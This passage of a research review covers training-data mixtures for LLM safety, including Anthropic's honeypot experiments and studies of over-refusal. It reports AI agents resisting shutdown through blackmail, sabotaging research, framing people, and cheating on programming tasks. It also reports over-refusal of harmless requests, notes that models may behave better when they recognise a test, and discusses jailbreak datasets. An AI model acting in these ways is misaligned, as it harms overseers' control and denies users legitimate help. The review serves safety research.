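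González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, showed that the effect is more general and does not depend on which function the model has to learn. Gonzalez (2015), in *The dual distribution*, a thesis chapter, gives the best training distribution its name. The dual of a deployment distribution p is

the q that minimises E[error on inputs from p after training on inputs from q]

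The expectation averages over possible training sets, target functions and noise, so the dual depends on p but not on the particular target function. A developer could therefore, in principle, find the dual before knowing the right answers.

The learning-curve formula gave a mild version of this result, since it favoured oversampling crisis messages even when all failures are equally bad. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on proportions that differ from deployment helps in many settings, even when learning from one kind of data doesn't help the model with the others.

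Which examples work best depends on the learner and on how many examples it gets. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) studied kernel regression, which predicts an output from the outputs of similar inputs and describes how some very wide neural networks learn. They derived a formula for its average error under any pair of training and test distributions, which let them adjust the probability of drawing each training image to lower the predicted error.

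The task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with every image equally likely in the test. With 30 training images, the best training distribution favoured the most typical-looking digits, whereas the extremes were best for the straight line. With more images, the best distribution was flatter, and a distribution tuned for a small training set could give worse results on a large one. In another example, the output depended on 60 features of the input, but 40 of them accounted for most of it. With fewer than 60 training examples, the model did better if the training data varied only those 40, although it then never learned the other 20.

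*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models that work out a new task from examples in the prompt. Each task was a linear regression with its own hidden coefficients, and the model was a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models. Some directions in the space of possible tasks were stronger than others, with the strength of the j-th direction proportional to j^(−s). A higher s concentrates the tasks in fewer directions.

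When pretraining included few distinct tasks, the model made smaller errors if s was higher in pretraining than in the test. It gained more from learning the main directions well than from learning all of them weakly. The advantage of a higher s shrank as the number of distinct tasks grew. Concentrating pretraining too heavily on the main directions made the errors larger.

In both studies, a mismatch between training and test distributions helped most when data was scarce, as it is for crisis conversations. But Canatar et al. and Letey et al. could calculate the error for any training distribution because their models were simple enough to solve. Canatar et al. also point out that their method requires the exact test distribution, which a developer may not have during training.

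### A problem that matched data cannot teach

Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proved that if *one-way functions* exist, there are problems that an efficient learner can master from some training distribution but that no efficient learner can master from the test distribution. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. Kernel regression and linear attention are fixed methods, so a mismatch might help them only by making up for a poor learner, and a better method might do best on matched data. The proof shows that, under its assumption, this is not always so.

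The proof hides a key in the data:

1. Take a family of yes-or-no functions on strings of n bits, in which a secret key of n bits selects the function. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without it, the answers look random, and no efficient learner that sees randomly chosen inputs can predict new answers much better than by tossing a coin.
2. Pick n special inputs out of the 2ⁿ possible ones. Change the function's answers on those inputs so that they spell out the key, one bit each.
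3. Test the learner on inputs drawn evenly from all 2ⁿ strings.

With n = 100, a random input is one of the special ones about eight times in 10²⁹. A learner that trained on a trillion inputs from the test distribution would almost certainly never see one, and would still be guessing. A learner that trained only on the special inputs would need about 520 draws, on average, to see all 100. It could then read off the key and answer every question correctly, even though the inputs it trained on almost never appear in the test.

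The matched sample contains enough information, because a learner with unlimited computing power could try every key until one fitted the examples. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed.

This problem is artificial because somebody had to plant the key. An earlier version of the proof is even more artificial. It encodes the key in the frequencies of the training inputs, using one probability for a 0 and twice that probability for a 1, so whoever builds the training set must already know the answer. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that this looks artificial and offers the version above as an improvement. The improved version still works only because a few examples are far more informative than the rest, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural problems have this property.

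The proof shows that matching deployment frequencies is not always best, but it does not show a chatbot developer how to find informative examples or whether any exist. A thousand demonstrations of good behaviour may fit many different rules. A paragraph explaining the reason for the behaviour could be more informative, because it may rule out most of those rules.

### Training on refusals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested this idea on an unusual kind of rare case. In 2025 it published fictional scenarios in which AI models from several companies, working as agents, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. These are *honeypot scenarios*, staged situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train the behaviour away after finding it in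 Claude 4.

They considered whether some part of training had rewarded such behaviour by accident, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety data, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats with no tools for the model to use. That had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. They suggest that when the safety data doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a good deal of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

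Someone who favours matching deployment could cite this failure as evidence for their view, because people were using Claude as an agent and its safety data did not reflect that.

The obvious remedy was to train on honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the test, in which an AI could use unethical means to achieve a strong goal. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI did not use those means. Averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

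The researchers got a much larger improvement by changing the responses. When generating the transcripts, they added an instruction to the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training and kept the resulting answers. These answers discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the earlier ones had simply not taken the chance to misbehave. The best instruction reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

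### Advice about someone else's dilemma

Anthropic then tried data that looked much less like the test. In the *difficult advice* dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier accidental blackout and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

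Three million tokens of this advice did as well on the honeypot tests as 85 million tokens of honeypots.

| Prompts | Responses | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | – | 22% |
| The AI faces a dilemma | Does not take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI faces a dilemma | Also reasons about the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The AI faces a dilemma | Also reasons about the ethics | 85 million | about 1% |
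| The user faces a dilemma | Before the final rewrite | variant of the set below | 19% |
| The user faces a dilemma | After the final rewrite | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows come from an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one step of a process to see how much it mattered. To make the advice data, Claude drafted a prompt and improved it. It then wrote a response with the relevant part of Anthropic's *constitution*, which describes how Claude should think and behave, in view, and rewrote the response to fit the constitution better. The rate was 2% without the improved prompts, within the margin of error of the full result, but 19% without the rewritten responses, hardly better than no extra training.

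So the advice prompts achieved little by themselves. Before its final rewrite, the advice data did worse than the honeypot data with ethical reasoning, although it was also much smaller. A fairer comparison would apply the same rewrite to 3 million tokens of honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues do not report one. The clearest finding is that better responses, with the prompts held roughly constant, cut the rate from 15% to 3% in one case and from 19% to 1% in the other. This agrees with the earlier argument that a developer can change the example answers instead of the mixture.

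The case for the advice prompts rests more on a second test, Anthropic's automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of those trained on either size of honeypot dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Both comparisons are only suggestive, because the advice data also had better responses, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways.

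If training on the honeypots fixes only the tested behaviour, the score improves while the underlying problem remains, so the developer also loses a way of detecting it.

### Documents, stories and tools that nobody used

If the model was falling back on science fiction, Anthropic could also train it on different fiction. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model, one that had only been pretrained, on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow the constitution. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. The model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail or anything else in the honeypots.

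The researchers also had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other documents about the constitution. Training on a large set of these, with an emphasis on stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on a different set of more than 300 million tokens cut it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added documents. These results are hard to compare with those from the advice experiments, which started from a much lower rate, but training on documents evidently required far more text.

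About 12,000 of the stories showed characters with good mental health who, for example, set boundaries or stayed calm in hard conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the focus on mental health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

These gains persisted through later training. The researchers put four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the three that had been trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage. The training did not work completely, however, since models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

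Most of Anthropic's reinforcement-learning prompts for harmlessness contained a harmful request or an attempted jailbreak, with little or no background. In the last experiment, the researchers kept the user's messages the same but added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied instructions from the system's operator. The tools were of no use for the requests, but the model still improved faster on the honeypot tests. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in its introduction, but calls the improvement small and significant in its detailed account. Since the tools and the new instructions were added together, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

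This change took the least effort of all. Supporters of matching would like it because it made the training data look more like an agent's work. But it also supports the fourth position, because a superficial resemblance was enough and nobody had to write an example of an agent in trouble.

Anthropic made all the tests in these experiments, as well as the constitution and most of the training data. It has used the methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out scenarios that the tests miss. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in real use.

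### The same examples with different lessons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of explanations more cleanly. A *model spec* is a document, like Anthropic's constitution, that sets out how a model should behave. Midtraining takes place between pretraining and fine-tuning, and in this study it meant training on synthetic documents about a spec.

In a toy experiment, two copies of a small Llama model were fine-tuned on identical conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on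 economics and culture. Because both copies had the same fine-tuning data, its proportions cannot explain why they generalised differently.

Li and colleagues then tested models in scenarios where an AI agent handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it. Their fine-tuning data contained only single questions and answers, with no tools. For two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, midtraining on the documents followed by fine-tuning cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7%. Without the documents, fine-tuning on responses that included the model's reasoning left it at 48% and 14%. Midtraining alone also fell well short of the combined result.

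Midtraining also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. For one of the two models, its advantage over fine-tuning with written-out reasoning disappeared when there was enough data, because both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero and left no measurable difference between them. A developer with plenty of good demonstrations may therefore gain little from midtraining, but rare cases seldom have that many.

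Li and colleagues also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the reasons for them and one added detailed sub-rules. Both longer specs led to better behaviour than the bare rules, and explanations did more than sub-rules to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. One of the Alibaba models did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations.

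These results show that the approach works on models other than Claude, but they are not an independent replication. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and three of the researchers behind it also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*.

### Tests at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

A team at Google DeepMind adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. The training data consisted of single questions asking for difficult advice. The team tested the model on four situations unlike that data: long conversations with a deluded user, tasks that rewarded breaking rules, the scenarios with a threatened email agent, and an adversary that adapted its approach over five turns. Fine-tuning on the advice brought what the team describes as mild to significant improvements on all four, with little change in general ability. Midtraining helped on most, but only after weeks of failed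 attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities.

To teach the model when to ask for clarification, the team generated conversations in which a user asked an unclear question and the model asked what they meant. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" The team's explanation is that if nearly every example has the form "if X, then Y", a model can lower its loss by always doing Y.

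Base rates matter here too, because a model learns the frequencies in its data even when the data was chosen for the lesson it teaches. To counter this, the team searched the data for patterns that came up too often and mixed it with the ordinary fine-tuning data. In one test, the team removed responses that opened by validating the user's emotions. The share of such openings in the model's own answers fell from 26% to 20%, while its score on conversations with deluded users hardly changed. A model can therefore pick up habits from its training data that don't show up in its score on a safety test.

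*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, tests a related idea with reinforcement learning. They replaced 5% of a standard training mixture with realistic, difficult conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks. They then compared the model with one that got the same amount of standard training, using 53 tests that were unlike the added data. The new model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. On the 16 tests that used data from real traffic, it did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

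Two further experiments tested whether what the model learned carried over to new subjects. When the added conversations were all about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests. The most striking improvement was on a test of whether it cheated at impossible programming tasks, where its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (a higher score means less cheating). When the researchers instead left health and science out of the added conversations, the model still improved on health questions.

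They also trained a model on all the added conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness instead. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven. As with Anthropic's advice data, adding the prompts was not enough to produce these gains.

This is the best evidence from outside Anthropic that a small amount of well-chosen data can improve behaviour in situations it doesn't cover. Many of the tests came from other researchers, and the comparison held the amount of training fixed. But Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test explanations against demonstrations, so their results support the broad claim about generalisation more strongly than Anthropic's claim about teaching reasons. The model also became somewhat more likely to refuse everyday requests.

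### Can a developer predict what will generalise?

A developer who chooses data this way has to predict what a model will learn from it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured how hard that is. They trained separate copies of four open models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value per copy, and observed how each copy's behaviour changed on 66 values. They tested how well those changes could be predicted before training.

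Comparing written descriptions of the values barely predicted the actual effects (rank correlation 0.05). The best method, which compared the model's internal activity when it acted on each value, reached 0.45, where the maximum possible for this type of method was about 0.89. So a developer who picks training data because it sounds related to a danger is doing little better than guessing, and one who uses the model's internal activity will still often be wrong. Alloula and colleagues' work on subgroups also supports using internal activity.

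Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They argue that safe behaviour is inherently harder to carry over to new tasks than the ability to do them. A drone that has learned to fly to many destinations can probably fly to a new one. But if it also has to avoid danger zones, a small change in destination may require a completely different route.

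For a simple type of control system, the best safe controller can provably change much more sharply than the best ordinary controller when the task changes slightly. This makes it harder to learn from examples, because the right answer for one task is less useful for predicting the right answer for a similar one. In experiments with a simulated drone and with a language model doing customer-relations work, the agents copied a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one on tasks they had trained on, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to copy on new tasks.

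If that holds generally, a few million tokens of advice cannot replace examples from many different tasks. The result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, because Slutzky and colleagues studied agents that learn by imitating a teacher, and imitation of good behaviour also worked poorly in the honeypot experiment until the responses included reasons. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations of tasks and dangers that simplify the relationship between them. An explanation might simplify that relationship for a language model, but neither group tested this.

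The choice also depends on how broad the failure is. Kutasov and colleagues still recommend direct training for narrow problems, such as a specific jailbreak, where the developer mainly wants to fix that one weakness. They treated blackmail differently because they saw it as a symptom of a wider problem. In such cases the developer needs to keep some test scenarios, and anything close to them, out of the training data, because otherwise a good score may mean only that the model has learned the test.

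## What rare-case data costs on ordinary requests

People who favour matching deployment and people who favour oversampling disagree about whether a lot of red-team data makes a language model worse for users who want nothing dangerous. The main worry is over-refusal, though extra safety data could also reduce a model's general ability.

Meta tested this in 2023 while training Llama 2. It kept about 900,000 examples of helpful answers fixed and trained versions of the model with different amounts of safety data, from none to all of its roughly 100,000 examples. Helpfulness scores stayed steady as the safety data grew. With all of the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. It refused a far larger share of 210 *borderline* prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

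People who favor oversampling can cite the 0.05% figure from this experiment, while those who favor matching deployment can cite its results on borderline prompts.

### The choice of test prompts

A refusal rate means little without knowing which prompts were tested. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on several sets of harmless prompts. Airavata, a model from India, refused 0.6% of the prompts in BOLD, which come from Wikipedia text about different groups of people, but 41% of those in OR-Bench, which superficially resemble unsafe requests. Llama 2 refused about 9% on BOLD and about 10% on OR-Bench, so it looks much more prone to over-refusal than Airavata on the first set and much less prone on the second.

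Llama 2's refusal rate on harmless requests also varies widely with the test. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that one version refused 0.2% of school maths problems and 56% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, which pairs them with harmful ones. When Al Hasan and Biswas asked Llama 2 how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), it declined to help "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process".

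To work out the cost to users as a whole, a developer needs the base rate of borderline prompts. If b is their share of harmless messages, then

overall false-refusal rate = (1 − b) · (rate on ordinary prompts) + b · (rate on borderline prompts)

Suppose a model refuses 0.05% of ordinary prompts and 25% of borderline ones. If one harmless message in 100 is borderline, the overall false refusal rate is about 0.3%, and borderline prompts account for five-sixths of the false refusals. If only one in 10,000 is borderline, the overall rate is barely above 0.05%. The experiments below give refusal rates for various kinds of prompt but don't estimate what share of harmless messages are borderline, so a developer can't work out from them how often an average user would run into a false refusal.

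An average refusal rate also wouldn't show who gets refused. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. An earlier version refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. A security researcher or a crime novelist might similarly get daily refusals that most users never see.

### Three variables that change together

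Adding safety data to a fixed body of general data increases both the number of safety examples and their share of the mixture. In Meta's experiment, the number rose from zero to 100,000 and the share from zero to about 10%, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. A third variable is whether the training data includes harmless borderline prompts as well as harmful ones. Many disagreements about "more safety data" come from confusing these three variables.

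### The share of safety data

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) varied the share of refusals in the training mixture without changing their number. The model has 1.7 billion parameters and works in Brazilian Portuguese. Each mixture contained the same 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with legitimate requests, and general data made up the remaining 10% to 60%. The second column below is calculated from those numbers.

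| General data | Refusals as a share of the mixture | Harmless requests refused, out of 34 | Harmful requests refused, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 11 | 16 |
| 40% | 51% | 3 | 15 |
| 50% | 42% | 2 | 14 |
| 60% | 34% | 4 | 15 |

Over-refusal fell steadily until general data reached half the mixture, then rose at 60%. The drop from eleven refusals to two is probably real, but the rise from two to four could easily be chance, since there was only one training run per mixture. Menezes and colleagues give the same caveat. The scan supports diluting refusals with general data, but it can't show which proportion is best.

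The run at the far end of this range used only safety data. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) had a small Llama 3 model answer each of 5,000 jailbreaks from the public WildJailbreak dataset 64 times. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers kept the 2,388 prompts that succeeded on some attempts but not all, and fine-tuned the model on the hardest half, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers.

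The attack success rate fell from 11.5% to 2.1%. But the model's refusal rate rose from 22% to 84% on harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, and from 4.5% to 32% on plain harmless prompts. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same number of plain harmless prompts instead, it refused 4.7% of plain ones, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the increase.

About 1,200 safety examples therefore seem to have harmed responses to ordinary requests more than Meta's 100,000 did. The obvious difference is that Meta's model was also trained on 900,000 helpful answers. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and test prompts, but the number of safety examples can't explain the result.

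The effect also depends on which safety examples are used, as well as on their share. In *DataRx*, two safety datasets had opposite effects when each was added at one safety example per hundred task examples. Without safety data, attacks on the fine-tuned Llama 3 succeeded 20% of the time on average. A random sample from Aegis lowered that rate to 7.5%, while one from BeaverTails raised it to 59%. *DataRx* attributes the rise to low-quality examples in BeaverTails. When the researchers instead chose the examples where the model's own answer differed most from the safe one, the rates were 4% with Aegis and 14% with BeaverTails.

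In all these runs, with safety data at a 1% share, accuracy on the task the model was learning generally changed by no more than about two percentage points. The safety benefit depended almost entirely on which examples the researchers picked. At other shares, the mixtures that made a model safer generally also made it refuse more harmless prompts.

### The number of safety examples

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence on quantity in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on three public safety datasets. For each dataset, they compared training on a random sample of 2,400 examples with training on the full set, using the same settings. The table shows average refusal rates over five tests made up of harmless prompts that look risky.

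| Dataset | Full size | Llama, 2,400 examples | Llama, full set | Qwen, 2,400 examples | Qwen, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 52% | 49% | 35% | 40% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 48% | 51% | 35% | 37% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 37% | 29% | 33% | 28% |

Using eight to eleven times as much TRIDENT data changed over-refusal by at most five percentage points, and did not always increase it. Using a hundred times as much WildJailbreak data reduced over-refusal, probably because WildJailbreak, unlike TRIDENT, includes harmless requests that resemble its harmful ones. Training on more of a dataset seems to teach a model more of whatever the dataset contains, including when not to refuse.

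*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), which introduced the WildJailbreak dataset, reports a similar result from mixing varying amounts of that data with a general instruction dataset. As the amount grew, the models became safer, and their scores on more than 15 tests of general ability did not get worse.

According to Li and colleagues, an earlier study by Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that a small amount of safety data greatly improved safety but that more than 2,000 examples increased over-refusal. This finding and the previous one seem to conflict, but they are compatible because the earlier study's data had no borderline examples.

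Li and colleagues also checked general ability. They fine-tuned a finished Llama 3.1 assistant on 2,400 examples of their own, half harmful and half borderline. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.4 to 66.9, and its score on school maths problems fell from 85.7 to 83.8. Its score on a science test rose slightly. Fine-tuning on the 19,000 examples of TRIDENT-Edge instead lowered the first two scores to 66.3 and 83.8, so eight times as much data lowered them hardly any further. Neither run included general data, which probably made the losses larger than they would be in a full post-training mixture.

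### Borderline data

Xue and colleagues suggest why refusals spread to harmless prompts. Suppose the training data contains a refusal of a request to "explain the steps" for breaking into an office filing cabinet and stealing documents. Besides the criminal part, the request contains harmless parts, namely the phrase "explain the steps", the filing cabinet and the office. A model that learns to refuse the request may associate all of these with refusing. The researchers call the harmless parts *refusal triggers*.

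To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to keep only its harmless content. The filing-cabinet request, for example, became one about retrieving documents legally. A Llama 3 model refused 4% of the rewritten prompts before fine-tuning on refusals alone, and all of them afterward.

They then used 248 of the rewritten prompts, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. For comparison, they used about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset instead. The starting model was a version of Llama 3 modified to remove its refusals, and the harmful training data was the same throughout. The columns for harmless prompts show the share refused, and the last column shows the share of harmful requests answered.

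| Training | Everyday dialogue | School maths | Borderline prompts | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning, 22,000 general examples | 57% | 96% | almost 100% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning, 248 matched examples | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 22,000 general examples | 7% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 248 matched examples | 4% | 0% | 57% | 25% |

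The matched examples caused far fewer false refusals than a general set about 90 times as large. They also let more harmful requests through, especially with reinforcement learning. In most of Xue and colleagues' results, refusals remain above the level of the original model, although they write that their method brings refusals below it.

The table's 96% refusal rate on school maths problems is suspiciously high for a model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions, so something about this fine-tuning recipe was probably unusually harmful. With reinforcement learning, the maths refusals disappeared and everyday dialogue was almost unaffected, but the model still refused nearly every borderline prompt. Meta found much the same pattern.

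Xue and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on the strange result. They replaced the 248 matched examples with looser rewrites that dropped some of the original details. Refusals of everyday dialogue rose from 21% to 55%, and to 60% with the loosest rewrites. So it mattered how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones, not just that they were included.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They first trained it only on refusals, using about 40,000 of them. Refusals of manipulative requests rose from 9% to 85%, and unsafe answers to harmful requests on other subjects fell from 26% to 0.1%. But on XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions with alarming wording, refusals rose from 2% to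 74%. XSTest isn't about political manipulation, so the model had evidently learned to refuse far more than its trainers wanted.

Even general harmless data limited unnecessary refusals. A model trained on about 32,000 refusals and 5,000 general harmless examples refused 15% of the prompts in XSTest, a test for over-refusal. The rate fell to 5% when the researchers replaced the answers in those 5,000 examples with the model's own, checked by a classifier.

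The same team also rewrote each harmful prompt as a pair of borderline prompts on the same topic, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless versions to the training data cut refusals of new harmless borderline prompts from 33% to 4%, while refusals of their harmful counterparts fell from 92% to 88%. On all the harmless data, the training also pulled the model towards its original behaviour, so ordinary fine-tuning might have done more damage.

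### Better judgement or just fewer refusals?

Borderline data could help in two ways. It might make the model more willing to answer everything, harmful requests included, or it might make the model better at telling the two apart. A measure called d′, from signal detection theory, separates these:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests blocked) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. d′ goes up if a model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but stays roughly the same if the model only becomes more likely to refuse requests of both kinds, because both terms rise.

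The next table applies this to three experiments. Gupta and colleagues repeated their run with one harmless jailbreak-style prompt for every harmful one. Li and colleagues compared 2,400 harmful examples with an equally large set that was half harmful and half borderline. The d′ values are calculated from the published percentages.

| Experiment | Without borderline data: blocked / refused | d′ | With borderline data: blocked / refused | d′ |
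|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 98% / 84% | 1.0 | 95% / 49% | 1.7 |
| López-Ávila and colleagues | 92% / 33% | 1.8 | 88% / 4% | 2.9 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama | 98% / 56% | 1.9 | 96% / 28% | 2.3 |

In all three, borderline data let a few more harmful requests through but made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This fits the odds formula from the case for matching deployment, because extra refusals raise the prior odds of harm, while borderline examples teach the model that alarming wording is weak evidence of harm. Meta later used borderline data to train Llama 3.

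Training on borderline data alone doesn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues tried it, the model answered 27% of harmful requests unsafely, and its d′ was 1.5, the lowest of their three mixtures.

The results of Gupta and colleagues are less encouraging than the table suggests. Their Llama 3 model had a d′ of 2.0 before any of this training. Both fine-tuned versions were worse at telling jailbreaks from harmless imitations, and they blocked more attacks only because they refused more of everything. With borderline data included, training on a random half of the prompts instead of the hardest half gave a d′ of 1.9, and 7.9% of attacks succeeded instead of 5.1%. Training on the hardest half therefore blocked more attacks but also made the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts.

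It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from the borderline prompts and how much from having any harmless data at all. Gupta and colleagues argue that plain harmless prompts would not help much because over-refusal does not occur on them, but neither they nor Li and colleagues trained on a mixture of red-team and plain prompts to test this. Xue and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tested the looser rewrites.

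Menezes and colleagues found something similar by trial and error. With general data at about half the mixture, their model still refused 8 of 34 harmless requests, including some about helping a friend in crisis. They then increased the helpful examples from 145 to 280, mostly by repeating good answers about crises, and refusals fell to 4. These numbers are too small to prove much, but this is the only one of these results that concerns someone in distress.

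### Comparing finished models

Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance across their 21 models. Models that rarely helped with harmful requests did not tend to refuse more harmless ones. One might expect them to if safety data always made models worse at handling harmless requests.

| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful OR-Bench prompts answered unsafely |
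|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen 2.5 did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, although Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 look like two ends of a trade-off. Models differ both in how readily they refuse and in how well they tell harmful prompts from harmless ones (d′). Across many developers these differences can cancel out, so a trade-off could still exist within every one of the 21 models. But a small model can have low rates of both kinds of failure, as Qwen 2.5 did, at least on these prompts.

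The correlation is also uncertain. With 21 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. The two language models that judged the responses agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.36), and such disagreement tends to make real correlations harder to detect. Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 32 models, by Justin Cui and colleagues, in which the safer models did refuse more harmless requests.

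Neither comparison isolates the effect of adding safety data, because the models differ in other ways too. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour stays fairly stable within a model family across sizes and generations. They inferred that post-training matters more than architecture, but they had no access to the training mixtures.

### What small models and short runs leave open

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, and size probably matters. After training on the same kind of mixture, Gupta and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model refused 30% to 51% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while their 3-billion-parameter model refused 52% to 72%. A much larger model might distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones with few or no borderline examples, but results from two model sizes are not enough to show this.

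The training also differed from a leading developer's. Gupta and colleagues trained a finished assistant for one pass on a small, mostly adversarial dataset, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. In a real post-training mixture, safety data may be a few per cent of millions of examples, as it was for Olmo 3, and reinforcement learning on other subjects follows. That later training might remove the over-refusal, the safety, or neither. Only Xue and colleagues included reinforcement learning, and it gave a noticeably different result on ordinary prompts.

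Several of the teams did only one training run per mixture, so they can't tell a small effect from chance. López-Ávila and colleagues studied only politics. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases like "I cannot", which misses other ways a model can get worse, such as answering half the question, burying the answer in warnings, or adding a suicide hotline number to a recipe.

These results are hard to apply to suicidal users because in nearly all of the experiments, the rare case was a harmful request and the right response was to refuse. For someone in crisis, a refusal is a failure. Training on good crisis conversations might make a model too quick to treat ordinary messages as crises, but it would not teach the model to stop answering. The harm to ordinary requests could be smaller or just different, and refusal rates wouldn't measure it.

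### An experiment that would settle it

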